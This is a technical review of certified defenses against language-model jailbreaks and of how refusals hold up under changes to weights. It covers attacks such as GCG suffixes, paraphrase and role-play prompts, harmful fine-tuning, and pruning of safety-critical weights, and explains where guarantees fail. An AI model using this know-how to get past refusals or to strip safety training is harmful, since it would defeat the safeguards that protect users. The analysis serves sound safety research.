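Gradient Cuff uses ten answers per estimate, which would certify almost nothing. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large models that are slow to answer. To adapt smoothing to models that answer questions about images, the paper has a judge classify each answer, so the guarantee covers only the judge's verdict. Pin-Yu Chen points out that keyword rules often fail where a verdict depends on context, and that AI judges may inherit biases from their training data.

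The radius also depends on how one measures distance. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads a total budget of 1.16 evenly can change each number by less than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Shifting the picture sideways by a few pixels can exceed that budget many times over, although a person would see the same picture.

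A Lipschitz-and-margin certificate gives the same kind of guarantee without noise. If moving the input by d can never change the refusal margin by more than Ld, a model with margin m keeps refusing within a distance of m/L. Randomized smoothing fits this pattern, with Φ⁻¹(p) as m and 1/σ as L. For an ordinary deep network, a useful L is hard to find. The simplest method limits how much each layer can amplify a change, then multiplies those limits. If each of 30 layers can at most double a change, L is about a billion, and a margin of 10 certifies a distance of only 0.00000001.

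### Random typos and fragile suffixes

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for tokens, so defenses for text use random edits. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a few percent of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

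The method defends well against GCG's suffixes because they stop working after a few typos. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against an undefended Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. When the method randomly replaced characters in more than six copies of each prompt, both rates fell below 1%. PAIR writes ordinary sentences, which survive typos better, so its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 fell only by half. The typos also made the models less useful. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

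Robey and colleagues also derive a guarantee, which assumes that the attack suffix is k-unstable, meaning it fails whenever at least k of its characters change. Given k, the lengths of the prompt and suffix, and the share of characters changed, they can calculate the chance α that one altered copy is harmless. The defense then takes a vote across copies. With ten copies, it succeeds if at least five are harmless, which happens 99.4% of the time when α is 0.8 but only 37% of the time when α is 0.4. The calculation is correct for k-unstable suffixes, but an attacker doesn't have to use one.

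Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success of GCG suffixes declined gradually as they changed more characters, and it did not reach zero. For random replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

With six characters changed, this gives 4.4%, and the figure never falls below 1.3%. They therefore weaken the strict assumption to allow an attack to succeed with probability at most ε once k characters have changed, and they estimate ε from data.

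The new assumption is more realistic, but the result is closer to a forecast about known attacks than a worst-case guarantee. Suffixes chosen to tolerate typos would follow a different curve, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that attackers don't search for them. Their ε also comes from an average over many attacks. If one suffix in 20 survived every edit and the rest always failed, the average would be 5%, but adding more copies would never stop that one suffix. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the stronger attack succeeded against SmoothLLM on 32% to 38% of requests, depending on the model.

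### Erasing what the attacker added

Erase-and-check gives an unconditional guarantee against a narrower class of attacks. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To defend against adversarial suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter labels any version harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

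If an attacker adds 20 tokens or fewer to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system rejects the prompt if the filter flags that request on its own. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. It was 92% for a filter built from Llama 2 and 100% for a fine-tuned DistilBERT, though the DistilBERT figure comes from 120 requests in the same collection as its training data. The certificate doesn't depend on the filter's margin, slope or curvature, so it holds however sharply the filter's output changes around the prompt.

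Insertions elsewhere in the prompt require more checks. For a 40-token prompt and a limit of 20 added tokens, the number of versions to check is as follows.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 620 billion |

Kumar and colleagues took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover one block of up to 30 tokens with DistilBERT, but 28 seconds to cover just six scattered tokens.

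More checks also mean more chances to reject a safe prompt. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts and 611 would reject nearly all of them. In practice, false alarms overlap heavily, and both filters accepted at least 97% of safe prompts when the limit was 20 tokens added at the end of the prompt. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when tokens could be inserted elsewhere.

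The guarantee holds only if the original request stays in the prompt word for word. It doesn't cover attacks that replace or delete even one word of the request, which Kumar and colleagues leave to future work. The guarantee also applies only to the filter's label, so it would hold even if the model behind the filter had no safety training.

### How many token changes can a certificate cover?

Chen and colleagues allow the attacker to replace tokens anywhere in the request. One of their defenses masks each token with probability β, repairs the text with another model and passes it to a safety detector. If the attacker has replaced d tokens, the noisy copies of the original and altered prompts can match only when the noise masks all d of them, which has probability β^d. A detector that flags a share p of the original's noisy copies must therefore flag at least

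p − (1 − β^d)

of the altered prompt's copies.

This bound weakens quickly as more tokens are replaced. With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, β^d is 1%, so even a detector that flags every noisy copy of the original prompt is guaranteed to flag only 1% of the altered prompt's copies. A majority vote would certify nothing. Chen and colleagues instead reject a prompt if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies are flagged, or about 1 in 22,000. At this threshold, the certificate covers one replaced token if the detector flags 99% of the original's copies, two if it flags 99.9%, and three if it flags 99.99%.

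With β = 0.1 and a related form of noise that replaces tokens at random, the best detector tested, built from GPT-4o, had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. A Llama-3-8B detector averaged 6.41 tokens in a separate test that kept the first ten tokens of each request fixed and added padding to the end. Raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average radius to zero in the configurations checked.

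The low threshold is also why Chen and colleagues certify a detector instead of the model's refusals. Rejecting a prompt because one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful is workable, but a guarantee that one answer in 22,000 will be safe is useless. The rule takes a lot of computation, however. They used a million noisy copies per request, and the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. A deployed detector would need about 100,000 copies of every user's prompt to have a 99% chance of catching a prompt exactly at the threshold. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because they chose the threshold and checked it on the same harmless prompts.

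The detectors can be ranked by average certified radius: 1.02 for Vicuna, 1.54 for Llama 3, 1.86 for Llama 2 and 2.02 for GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues found the same order among the three open models under GCG without any defense, with refusal rates of 0% for Vicuna, 34% for Llama 3 and 48% for Llama 2. Under AutoDAN, an attack that writes more natural text, Llama 3 did slightly better than Llama 2. Three models are too few to show that certified radius predicts attack success, and the radii are for prompted detectors, while the attack results are for the models' own refusals.

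*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger radius. Its method hides a random part of the request from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and takes a majority vote over many such partial views. With 70% of the tokens visible, the reported average certified radius is 14.6 tokens on GCG attacks.

The proof does not support this figure. Let ρ be the chance that a partial view contains none of the tokens the attacker changed. The theorem requires refusals to lead compliance by more than 1 − 2ρ, but its proof gives 2(1 − ρ). With 70% of tokens visible and one changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the required lead is 40 percentage points according to the theorem and 140 according to the proof, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 100. A model that refuses unless it sees one particular trigger word shows that the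 theorem is wrong. Refusals lead by 100 points on the original request, but once the attacker inserts the trigger, 70% of the views contain it and the model complies on most views.

The table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radii their proof allows. It also shows their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens visible | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
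|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Even if the theorem were correct, it would allow at most seven changed tokens at the 70% setting, given the number of samples used. The defense may still work against known attacks. It reportedly cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the error in the proof does not affect that measurement.

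### When the attacker rewrites the request

A certificate covers a limited number of token changes, but an attacker only needs to preserve the meaning of the request. "How do I pick a lock?" and "Explain how burglars open a door without the key" ask for much the same thing but share almost no words, so a certificate for one with a radius of two tokens, or even 14, doesn't cover the other. Role-play prompts can add hundreds of tokens, far more than the 20 or 30 in the tests of erase-and-check. In a Crescendo conversation, the attacker may never type the harmful request in one piece, so there may be no original prompt to measure distance from.

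A few edits can also make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens in each request whose removal would eliminate the harmful meaning. On average, a certificate could cover only 2.12 replaced tokens before it included harmless requests, so the GPT-4o detector's radius of 2.02 is close to the useful limit. When they used GPT-4o to repair masked text, the average radius for a Llama-3-8B detector rose to 2.76, which is above that limit, so some of the increase may come from flagging text that is no longer harmful. Adding the suffix "Do not answer this" to a dangerous question also arguably makes it benign.

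Smoothing can make a model easier to attack with natural text. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that puts examples of a model obeying harmful requests before the real request. Vicuna refused 66% of these prompts without a defense, but only 16% with a smoothing defense that randomly replaced tokens and repaired the text. They say their guarantees are less effective against long, natural-looking prompts, and the guarantees do not cover inserted or deleted tokens.

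The obvious reply is to smooth over meanings instead of spellings. Robey and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt in place of adding typos. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work on text classifiers, including a certificate by Ye and colleagues for words replaced with synonyms from a fixed list and a semantic smoothing method by Zhao and colleagues. (Cheng and colleagues call their own method "Certified Semantic Smoothing", but it counts token edits.)

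In principle, randomly paraphrasing each prompt before the model reads it could answer this objection. Let T be the total variation distance between the distribution of paraphrases of the original request and that of the attacker's version, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of texts. If the model refuses a share p of the original's paraphrases, it must refuse at least p − T of the paraphrases of the attacker's version. With p = 0.95 and T = 0.2, it must refuse at least 75%, however many words the attacker changed. A perfect paraphraser would produce the same distribution for every wording of a request, so T would be zero.

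It is hard to prove a limit on T for a paraphraser. For random masking, T is exactly 1 − β^d because the developer chose the masking rule. A paraphraser is usually another language model, so T has no such formula, and an attacker can search for wordings it handles badly. Measuring T on known jailbreaks would again give a result only about those jailbreaks.

Experiments with text repair suggest that this is also a practical problem. When Chen and colleagues asked Vicuna or Llama 3 to restore noisy prompts, the models followed the instructions so poorly that the certified radius fell to zero. A repair model can also change the request itself, as in one of their examples, where a request to "hack into" a corporate network became a request to "log into" one.

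## What surrounds a safety-trained model in weight space?

Certificates for prompts do not protect against someone who changes the model's weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) mapped how refusals respond to such changes in four open chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. For each model, they drew a random direction in weight space and scaled it so that each layer's part was as long as that layer's weights. They moved the model along this direction in 20 steps, from −0.5 to 0.5. At 0.1, each layer's weights have changed by 10% of their length. Because the steps are relative to each layer's weights, rescaling one layer against another does not distort the map.

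At each position, Peng and colleagues gave the model 80 plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if the model's response contained no stock refusal phrase.

### A flat floor with a steep edge

All four models kept refusing almost everything while the changes to their weights were small. Beyond a certain distance, the attack success rate jumped almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. They found the same shape when they used two random directions at once, tried a second set of harmful requests, and replaced the phrase search with a classifier.

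The phrase search exaggerates how dangerous the models become outside the basin, because it counts gibberish as compliance. At −0.5 and 0.5, Llama 2 produced only fragments of text. It stayed fluent up to about 0.4, so over part of the range it wrote well and no longer refused. Its answers there could still be weak. At −0.25, for example, it agreed to write a guide to creating computer viruses, but the guide began by advising the reader to identify the needs of the person they were trying to help.

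At −0.25 along the same direction, Llama 2 solved a simple word problem correctly but complied with the virus request. At 0.25, it refused the virus request but responded that the word problem was unclear. The ability that fails first can therefore depend on the direction, even when the direction is random.

Peng and colleagues also tested Llama 2 on three subjects from the MMLU exam. Because the scores changed gradually, with no steep edge, they concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. This is probably wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the exam's likelihood-based scoring. When they scored generated answers for every ability, they found basins for general knowledge, math and coding too. The coding score of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.88 without noise, 0.86 with noise of 0.002 per weight, 0.74 at 0.004 and zero at 0.006.

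A step would make sense if each refusal holds until noise exceeds its margin, the gap in score between refusing and complying. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that small weight changes act mainly by shifting a model's output scores. If most harmful requests have similar refusal margins, the refusals will fail at similar distances, producing a jump in the total. Chen and colleagues doubt that thresholds are the full explanation, because the wording of answers changes inside a basin. But this also fits the margin account, since noise can easily change which of two near-equal phrases comes next without closing the much larger gap between refusing and complying. A wide basin may therefore partly reflect large margins rather than low curvature.

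### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarize a basin with a score called VISAGE, which they compute from positions drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate), over positions where the rate is below 100%

They average the result over three random directions, after finding that eight gave nearly the same value for Llama 2. A higher score is meant to indicate a safer model. The scores depend heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's first message.

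| Model | Default prompt | No prompt | Role-play prompt | Llama 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none exists | 81.10 | 78.40 | 90.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.32 | 80.68 | 86.56 | 85.32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 75.54 | 73.69 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 74.11 | 20.78 | 52.65 | 85.66 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.61 | 81.62 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 82.03 | 56.13 | 77.13 | 80.18 |

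Removing the default prompt lowered the score of every model that had one. The role-play prompt, which told the model that it was an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", usually lowered scores less than removing the prompt did, and it slightly raised two of them. Llama 2's prompt, which explicitly asks for safe answers, lowered the scores of Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3 compared with their own default prompts, although Peng and colleagues write that it "universally enhances safety across models".

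The older Mistral model's VISAGE score ranges from 20.78 to 85.66 depending on the prompt, with the same weights. This range is far wider than the gap between any two models using their default prompts. VISAGE therefore measures a model together with its prompt, so a ranking of models could change if an evaluator used different prompts.

Another problem is that the formula leaves out every position where the attack success rate reaches 100%. Two models might refuse everything inside their basins and nothing outside, with one basin's edge at 0.1 and the other's at 0.4. Both would score 100, although one basin is four times as wide. Averaging over every position would give 20 and 80. A position that worsens from 99% to 100% attack success even raises the score, because it drops out of the average. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a measure for future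 work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) nevertheless uses VISAGE to measure the basin's volume.

VISAGE is meant to predict how well a model's refusals survive fine-tuning, but the evidence that it does is weak. Peng and colleagues compared Llama 2, which has a VISAGE score of 85.32, with Vicuna v1.5, which scores 73.26 (77.37 in the system-prompt experiment). After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After a hundred examples, they complied with 95.4% and 96.7%. The order matches the prediction, but with only two models it could easily match by chance, and both had lost nearly all their refusals. Vicuna also refused slightly less often before any fine-tuning, so ranking the models by their initial attack success rates would have given the same order.

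Researchers have since used VISAGE to compare defenses. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B scored 56.1 after its method was used to restore refusals to a fine-tuned model, higher than with the alternatives it tested. This comparison shows which repaired model tolerates random noise better, but not whether that model would also tolerate a second round of harmful fine-tuning.

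### Weight noise also breaks jailbreaks

Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarial prompts that GCG and PAIR had produced against Llama 2 and Vicuna, taken from the public collection JailbreakBench. Slightly changing the weights of either model often made these prompts fail. The collection had only six prompts for Llama 2, four of which worked on the original weights, so a single prompt changes the success rate by 17 percentage points.

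This is the weight-space version of the narrow peak around GCG prompts. Selection explains part of both effects. The attacker searched for a prompt that works on one exact set of weights, so almost any change to those weights is likely to make the prompt less effective. The result is weak evidence about how many other jailbreaks exist for the altered model. Peng and colleagues mention adding noise to the weights before each answer as a simple defense, but note that an attacker could optimize a prompt against several noisy copies at once.

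Adding noise to a model's weights can also make it refuse ordinary harmful requests more often. Without a system prompt, Vicuna complied with more of these requests at its original weights than at some nearby ones, so its safety training had evidently not reached the safest nearby weights in that setting.

### Random directions and the worst direction

Chen and colleagues studied newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They added noise of the same size to every weight instead of scaling it by layer. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the basin for general knowledge, but in Mistral it was much narrower.

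Basins also grew with model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B had almost no basin, and its scores changed smoothly, as they do in small networks. Qwen2.5-7B had clear basins, and those of Qwen2.5-32B were nearly twice as wide. Peng and colleagues similarly found a wider basin in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B. Chen and colleagues infer that larger models resist fine-tuning and jailbreaks better, but they did not test this by attacking models of different sizes.

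Different random directions gave almost identical curves. Chen and colleagues found with 99% confidence that, at one noise level, more than 90% of all directions left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged. Such a test gives strong evidence about accidental changes to the weights, but it can't rule out a few disastrous directions, because random sampling would almost never hit them.

Such directions exist. Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to find the direction that does the most damage over a given distance, and every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

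Most real changes fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B along two gradients, one from training data with secretly insecure code and one from the same tasks with secure code. General knowledge held up over a similarly wide range in both directions, but the safety basin was much narrower in the insecure direction, so a model moving that way can lose its refusals while keeping its general knowledge.

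### What the size of a basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues turn the random-noise result into a worst-case bound by applying the randomized-smoothing certificate to weights instead of prompts. If a model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight answers an average share p of harmful requests safely, then after fine-tuning moves the weights a distance D in any direction, the model with the same noise still answers an average share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ) safely.

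For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The guaranteed share then falls to one half at D = 0.003 × 1.28, or about 0.004. They list a larger guaranteed distance of 0.01, which would need a p of about 0.9996. The table compares the guaranteed distance with the distances they measured for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Change to the weights | Distance |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed region | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 |
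| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| The same with a higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| The developer's own long-context version | 152 |
| Typical random noise at σ = 0.003 | 251 |

(An appendix gives σ as 0.03, so some of these figures could be off by a factor of ten, which would not change the picture much.)

Every fine-tuning run in the table falls outside the guaranteed region but well inside the random basin. Chen and colleagues take the runs' position inside the basin as support for the idea that harmless fine-tuning preserves a model's abilities. But the harmful run is inside the basin too, at a distance about 3,500 times shorter than the noise, and they say harmful fine-tuning makes refusals collapse rapidly. An evaluator therefore can't determine whether a fine-tuned model is still safe by comparing the distance it moved with the width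 of the random basin.

As with prompts, the guarantee covers only the noisy model. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could add fresh noise to customers' models, but someone who downloads the weights can run them without the noise.

For prompts, Chen and colleagues apply the link between input changes and weight changes to the embedding matrix, replacing D in the formula with the distance between the old and new embeddings. They call this analysis heuristic because it considers only the first layer and does not apply to attacks that greatly change the number of tokens. With the same σ and p, the total embedding distance would have to stay below about 0.004. They give as examples of close enough tokens the same word with and without a leading space, and some punctuation marks. Changing the matrix would also alter every other occurrence of the replaced token in the prompt, so the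 equivalence is exact only if that token appears nowhere else. A jailbreak that rewrites a sentence is far outside this bound, and a wide basin in weight space gives almost no protection against it.

### How a basin can be wide and still easy to leave

Wide basins and refusals that collapse after a tiny change seem to contradict each other, but a short calculation shows how both can be true. Take a smooth refusal loss at a minimum, for a model with n weights. Suppose the loss has curvature λ in d directions and is perfectly flat in all the others. A step of length r in one of the curved directions raises the loss by

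½λr²

A random step of the same length spreads itself evenly over all n directions, so on average only a fraction d/n of its squared length lies in the curved ones. It raises the loss by

½λr² × d/n

The worst step therefore raises the loss n/d times as much as the average step of the same length. For a model with a billion weights and 100 curved directions, the ratio is 10⁹/100, or 10⁷. Because the loss grows with the square of the distance, the worst step can raise it as much as a random step that is √(10⁷), or about 3,200, times longer.

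| Curved directions out of a billion | Worst damage ÷ average damage | How much shorter the worst step can be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000,000 | 31,600 times |
| 100 | 10,000,000 | 3,200 times |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 320 times |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 | Equally long |

This explains the puzzling distances for Qwen2.5-7B. Random noise with a length of 251, spread over 7 billion directions, moves the model by only about 0.03 within any particular set of 100 directions. If those 100 were the ones that mattered, a fine-tuning step of 0.071 that lay entirely within them would move the model more than twice as far in those directions. The figure of 100 is made up, and no real update lies entirely within such a set, but the example shows how a much shorter step can do more damage.

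The calculation also casts doubt on the idea that larger models' greater tolerance of random noise protects them from the worst step. If a larger model has the same λ and d, the total length of random noise it can tolerate grows with the square root of n, but the worst step is as harmful as before. Chen and colleagues measured noise per weight, which removes this automatic growth, so the improvement they found in larger models is real. It could come from lower total curvature or larger refusal margins, but we can't infer from either how the single worst direction changed.

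The assumption of a few curved directions fits the usual pattern in trained networks, which Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes as a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated large ones. Activation space is similarly uneven. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured the curvature of a model's behavior under activation steering and found that pushing along the sharpest directions reversed the intended behavior in all 36 settings tested, including refusal in a Llama model.

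The assumption that the model sits at a minimum is less certain. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the eigenvalues of the language-modeling loss for OpenAI's 120-billion-weight open model on ordinary text. Some were large and negative, so the loss curves downwards in some directions. The paper did not measure a refusal loss, but if refusal losses also have negative eigenvalues, these partly cancel the positive ones in the trace, and random noise then makes the surface look even flatter than it is.

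### Finding the directions that matter

A pruning experiment gives direct evidence that the damage depends on where the change is made. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama 2 chat models that matter for refusing but not for general ability. They scored each weight by its size times the slope of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They calculated one score on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary answers, then selected the weights that scored high on the first but not the second.

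Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, both for plain requests and under two kinds of attack. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original model. When weights were removed at random instead, accuracy had fallen below 50% by the time 10% were gone, and safety had declined noticeably. Wei and colleagues also had to spare the generally useful weights, because when they removed the weights with the highest refusal scores without this step, the refusals disappeared but accuracy fell to about 35%.

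Removing directions within each weight matrix, instead of single weights, had a similar result. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions (about 2.5%) could raise attack success to 71% on plain requests and 97% with adversarial suffixes, while accuracy stayed at 58%.

The experiment supports the idea behind the calculation but not a ratio as large as 10⁷. If sensitivity were spread evenly over 3% of the weights, n/d would be only about 33. But there may be far fewer sensitive directions than weights involved, since one direction can combine millions of weights. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) argues that safety information is spread over directions that don't line up with individual weights. The calculation also applies to small changes in the weights, and pruning is a large one.

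In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), Qi, Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on newer models, adding Gaussian noise to weights instead of deleting them. They ranked the weights by the slope of a safety score times the typical spread of the weights, then added noise to either the top 1% or a random 1%. GPT-4o judged the answers to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

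| Model | No noise | Noise on a random 1% | Noise on the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 24.2% |

For the smaller Llama model, adding noise to only the top 0.1% raised the attack success rate to 42.4%. Both this ranking and the one by Wei and colleagues use the slope of a safety measure. If the slope were zero, as the idealized calculation assumes, neither ranking would work, so both slope and curvature probably contribute to fragility in weight space.

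In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the basin's shape along two directions. One, the alignment direction, runs from a base model's weights to those of its safety-trained version. The other is the direction the weights move during fine-tuning on harmful data. For each, they recorded the largest relative change that left the model safe.

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
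|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin, long in one direction and short across it. The long direction is also limited, because moving backwards along it far enough leads to the base model, which never learned to refuse.

They then overgeneralize by treating every direction perpendicular to the alignment direction as dangerous. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate large random changes to their weights. The basin must therefore be narrow in some perpendicular directions but wide in most. Since almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, it is unsurprising that the harmful direction is too.

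The AsFT defense penalizes any movement perpendicular to the alignment direction during fine-tuning. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, it reduced Llama 2's share of harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0%, with the same accuracy on the task. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead did not help. Since most possible updates are nearly perpendicular to that direction, part of the benefit could come from keeping the update small. Comparing AsFT with a penalty on the total size of the update would help test this.

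### Which measure for which attacker?

Average-case measures, such as VISAGE and the width of the random basin, are suited to weight changes that are unrelated to refusals. Hardware errors and rounding the weights to save memory are roughly of this kind. A developer can therefore get some evidence of whether a model will still refuse after rounding by adding random noise about as large as the rounding error to its weights.

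For fine-tuning, the relevant measures are the slope and curvature of the refusal loss along the update. If a fine-tuning service has access to a customer's data, it can estimate the update's direction from the first few gradients and check how far the model can safely move that way. If it doesn't, only a worst-case measure covers every possible dataset, but the region guaranteed for Qwen is too small to include even the gentlest fine-tuning run in the table.

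An attacker who holds the weights has no reason to keep the change small, but does need the model to remain useful afterwards. The best measure of vulnerability is therefore how much general ability the model loses by the time its refusals are gone. Wei and colleagues measured almost exactly this and found that Llama 2 lost a few percentage points at most. Sharpness within a fixed radius is only a rough substitute, because it also counts directions that destroy the model's general ability along with its refusals.

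An attacker who can only write prompts cannot change the weights. The bound that connects weight changes to prompt changes covers little more than a missing space or a swapped punctuation mark, so to predict jailbreaks an evaluator still has to measure the refusal margin and how it changes with the prompt.

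## Why does brief fine-tuning remove refusals?

Harmful fine-tuning can remove refusals that survive random noise, even when it changes the model's weights thousands of times less than the noise does. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed how little training this takes in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on several kinds of data, then gave the models 330 harmful instructions based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5.

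Some fine-tuning datasets contained 10 to 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such examples cost less than $0.20 and made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten handwritten examples with no toxic content, which taught the model to put obedience first and to open its answers by agreeing, had almost the same effect. Ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened refusals, though less. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train the safety behavior that the small datasets undid.

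Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) fine-tuned five open models with LoRA on ten synthetic harmful examples, and also tested Llama-3.1-8B after harmless training. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts.

| Fine-tuning data | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 70.5% | 69.0% | 75.0% |
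| Math problems (GSM8K) | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.0% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 35.0% | 33.0% | 38.0% |
| General instructions (OpenOrca) | 37.0% | 34.5% | 39.5% |

Larger size gave little protection. After the ten harmful examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights complied with 71% of AdvBench requests and one with 7 billion complied with 74%. The figures come without error ranges, so small differences between them mean little.

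### A path that bends towards the refusals

It is harder to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data removes refusals. If only a few directions in weight space matter for refusals, an update for an unrelated task should barely move the weights along them, just as a random step would. Springer and colleagues argue that this may be true at first, but that the path of training then curves towards those directions.

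They start with the Fisher information matrix F, computed on safe answers. Its d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span what they call the sensitive subspace, and P is the projection onto it. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights. Their "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

1. Refusals depend on few directions. The d-th largest eigenvalue of F is at least λ, and all the smaller ones add up to at most ε.
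2. Fine-tuning starts out harmlessly. The part of g inside the sensitive subspace has length at most ε.
3. The path bends. The length of F^½ P(∇g)g is at least γ.

∇g is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, so (∇g)g describes how the gradient changes as fine-tuning moves the weights along it. The condition therefore involves the curvature of two different losses, since F describes how sharply the refusals respond to a change in the weights.

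Two theorems follow. One gives the damage from moving into the sensitive subspace. If the weights have moved by Δθ, the refusal loss (here the drop in the log-probability of the original safe answers) has risen by at least

½ ‖F^½ P Δθ‖², minus an error that grows with the cube of the distance moved

The other theorem concerns how far the weights move into that subspace. After training for a time t,

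‖F^½ P Δθ‖ ≥ ½γt² − εt, minus an error that grows with t³

For small learning rates, t is the learning rate times the number of steps. If ε is negligible, combining the two theorems gives a rise of about γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let a control the new task and s control the refusals, with both starting at zero, and suppose

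fine-tuning loss = −a − 0.2as

rise in refusal loss = 50s²

At the start, changing s has no effect on the fine-tuning loss, so training moves only a. Once a is positive, increasing s also lowers the loss, so training increases s too. For small t, a is about t and s is about 0.1t², so the refusal loss rises by about 0.5t⁴, which is 0.03 at t = 0.5, 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2. A defense that blocked only the initial gradient's effect on s would not prevent this rise, because that effect is zero.

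### Gaps in the fourth-power law

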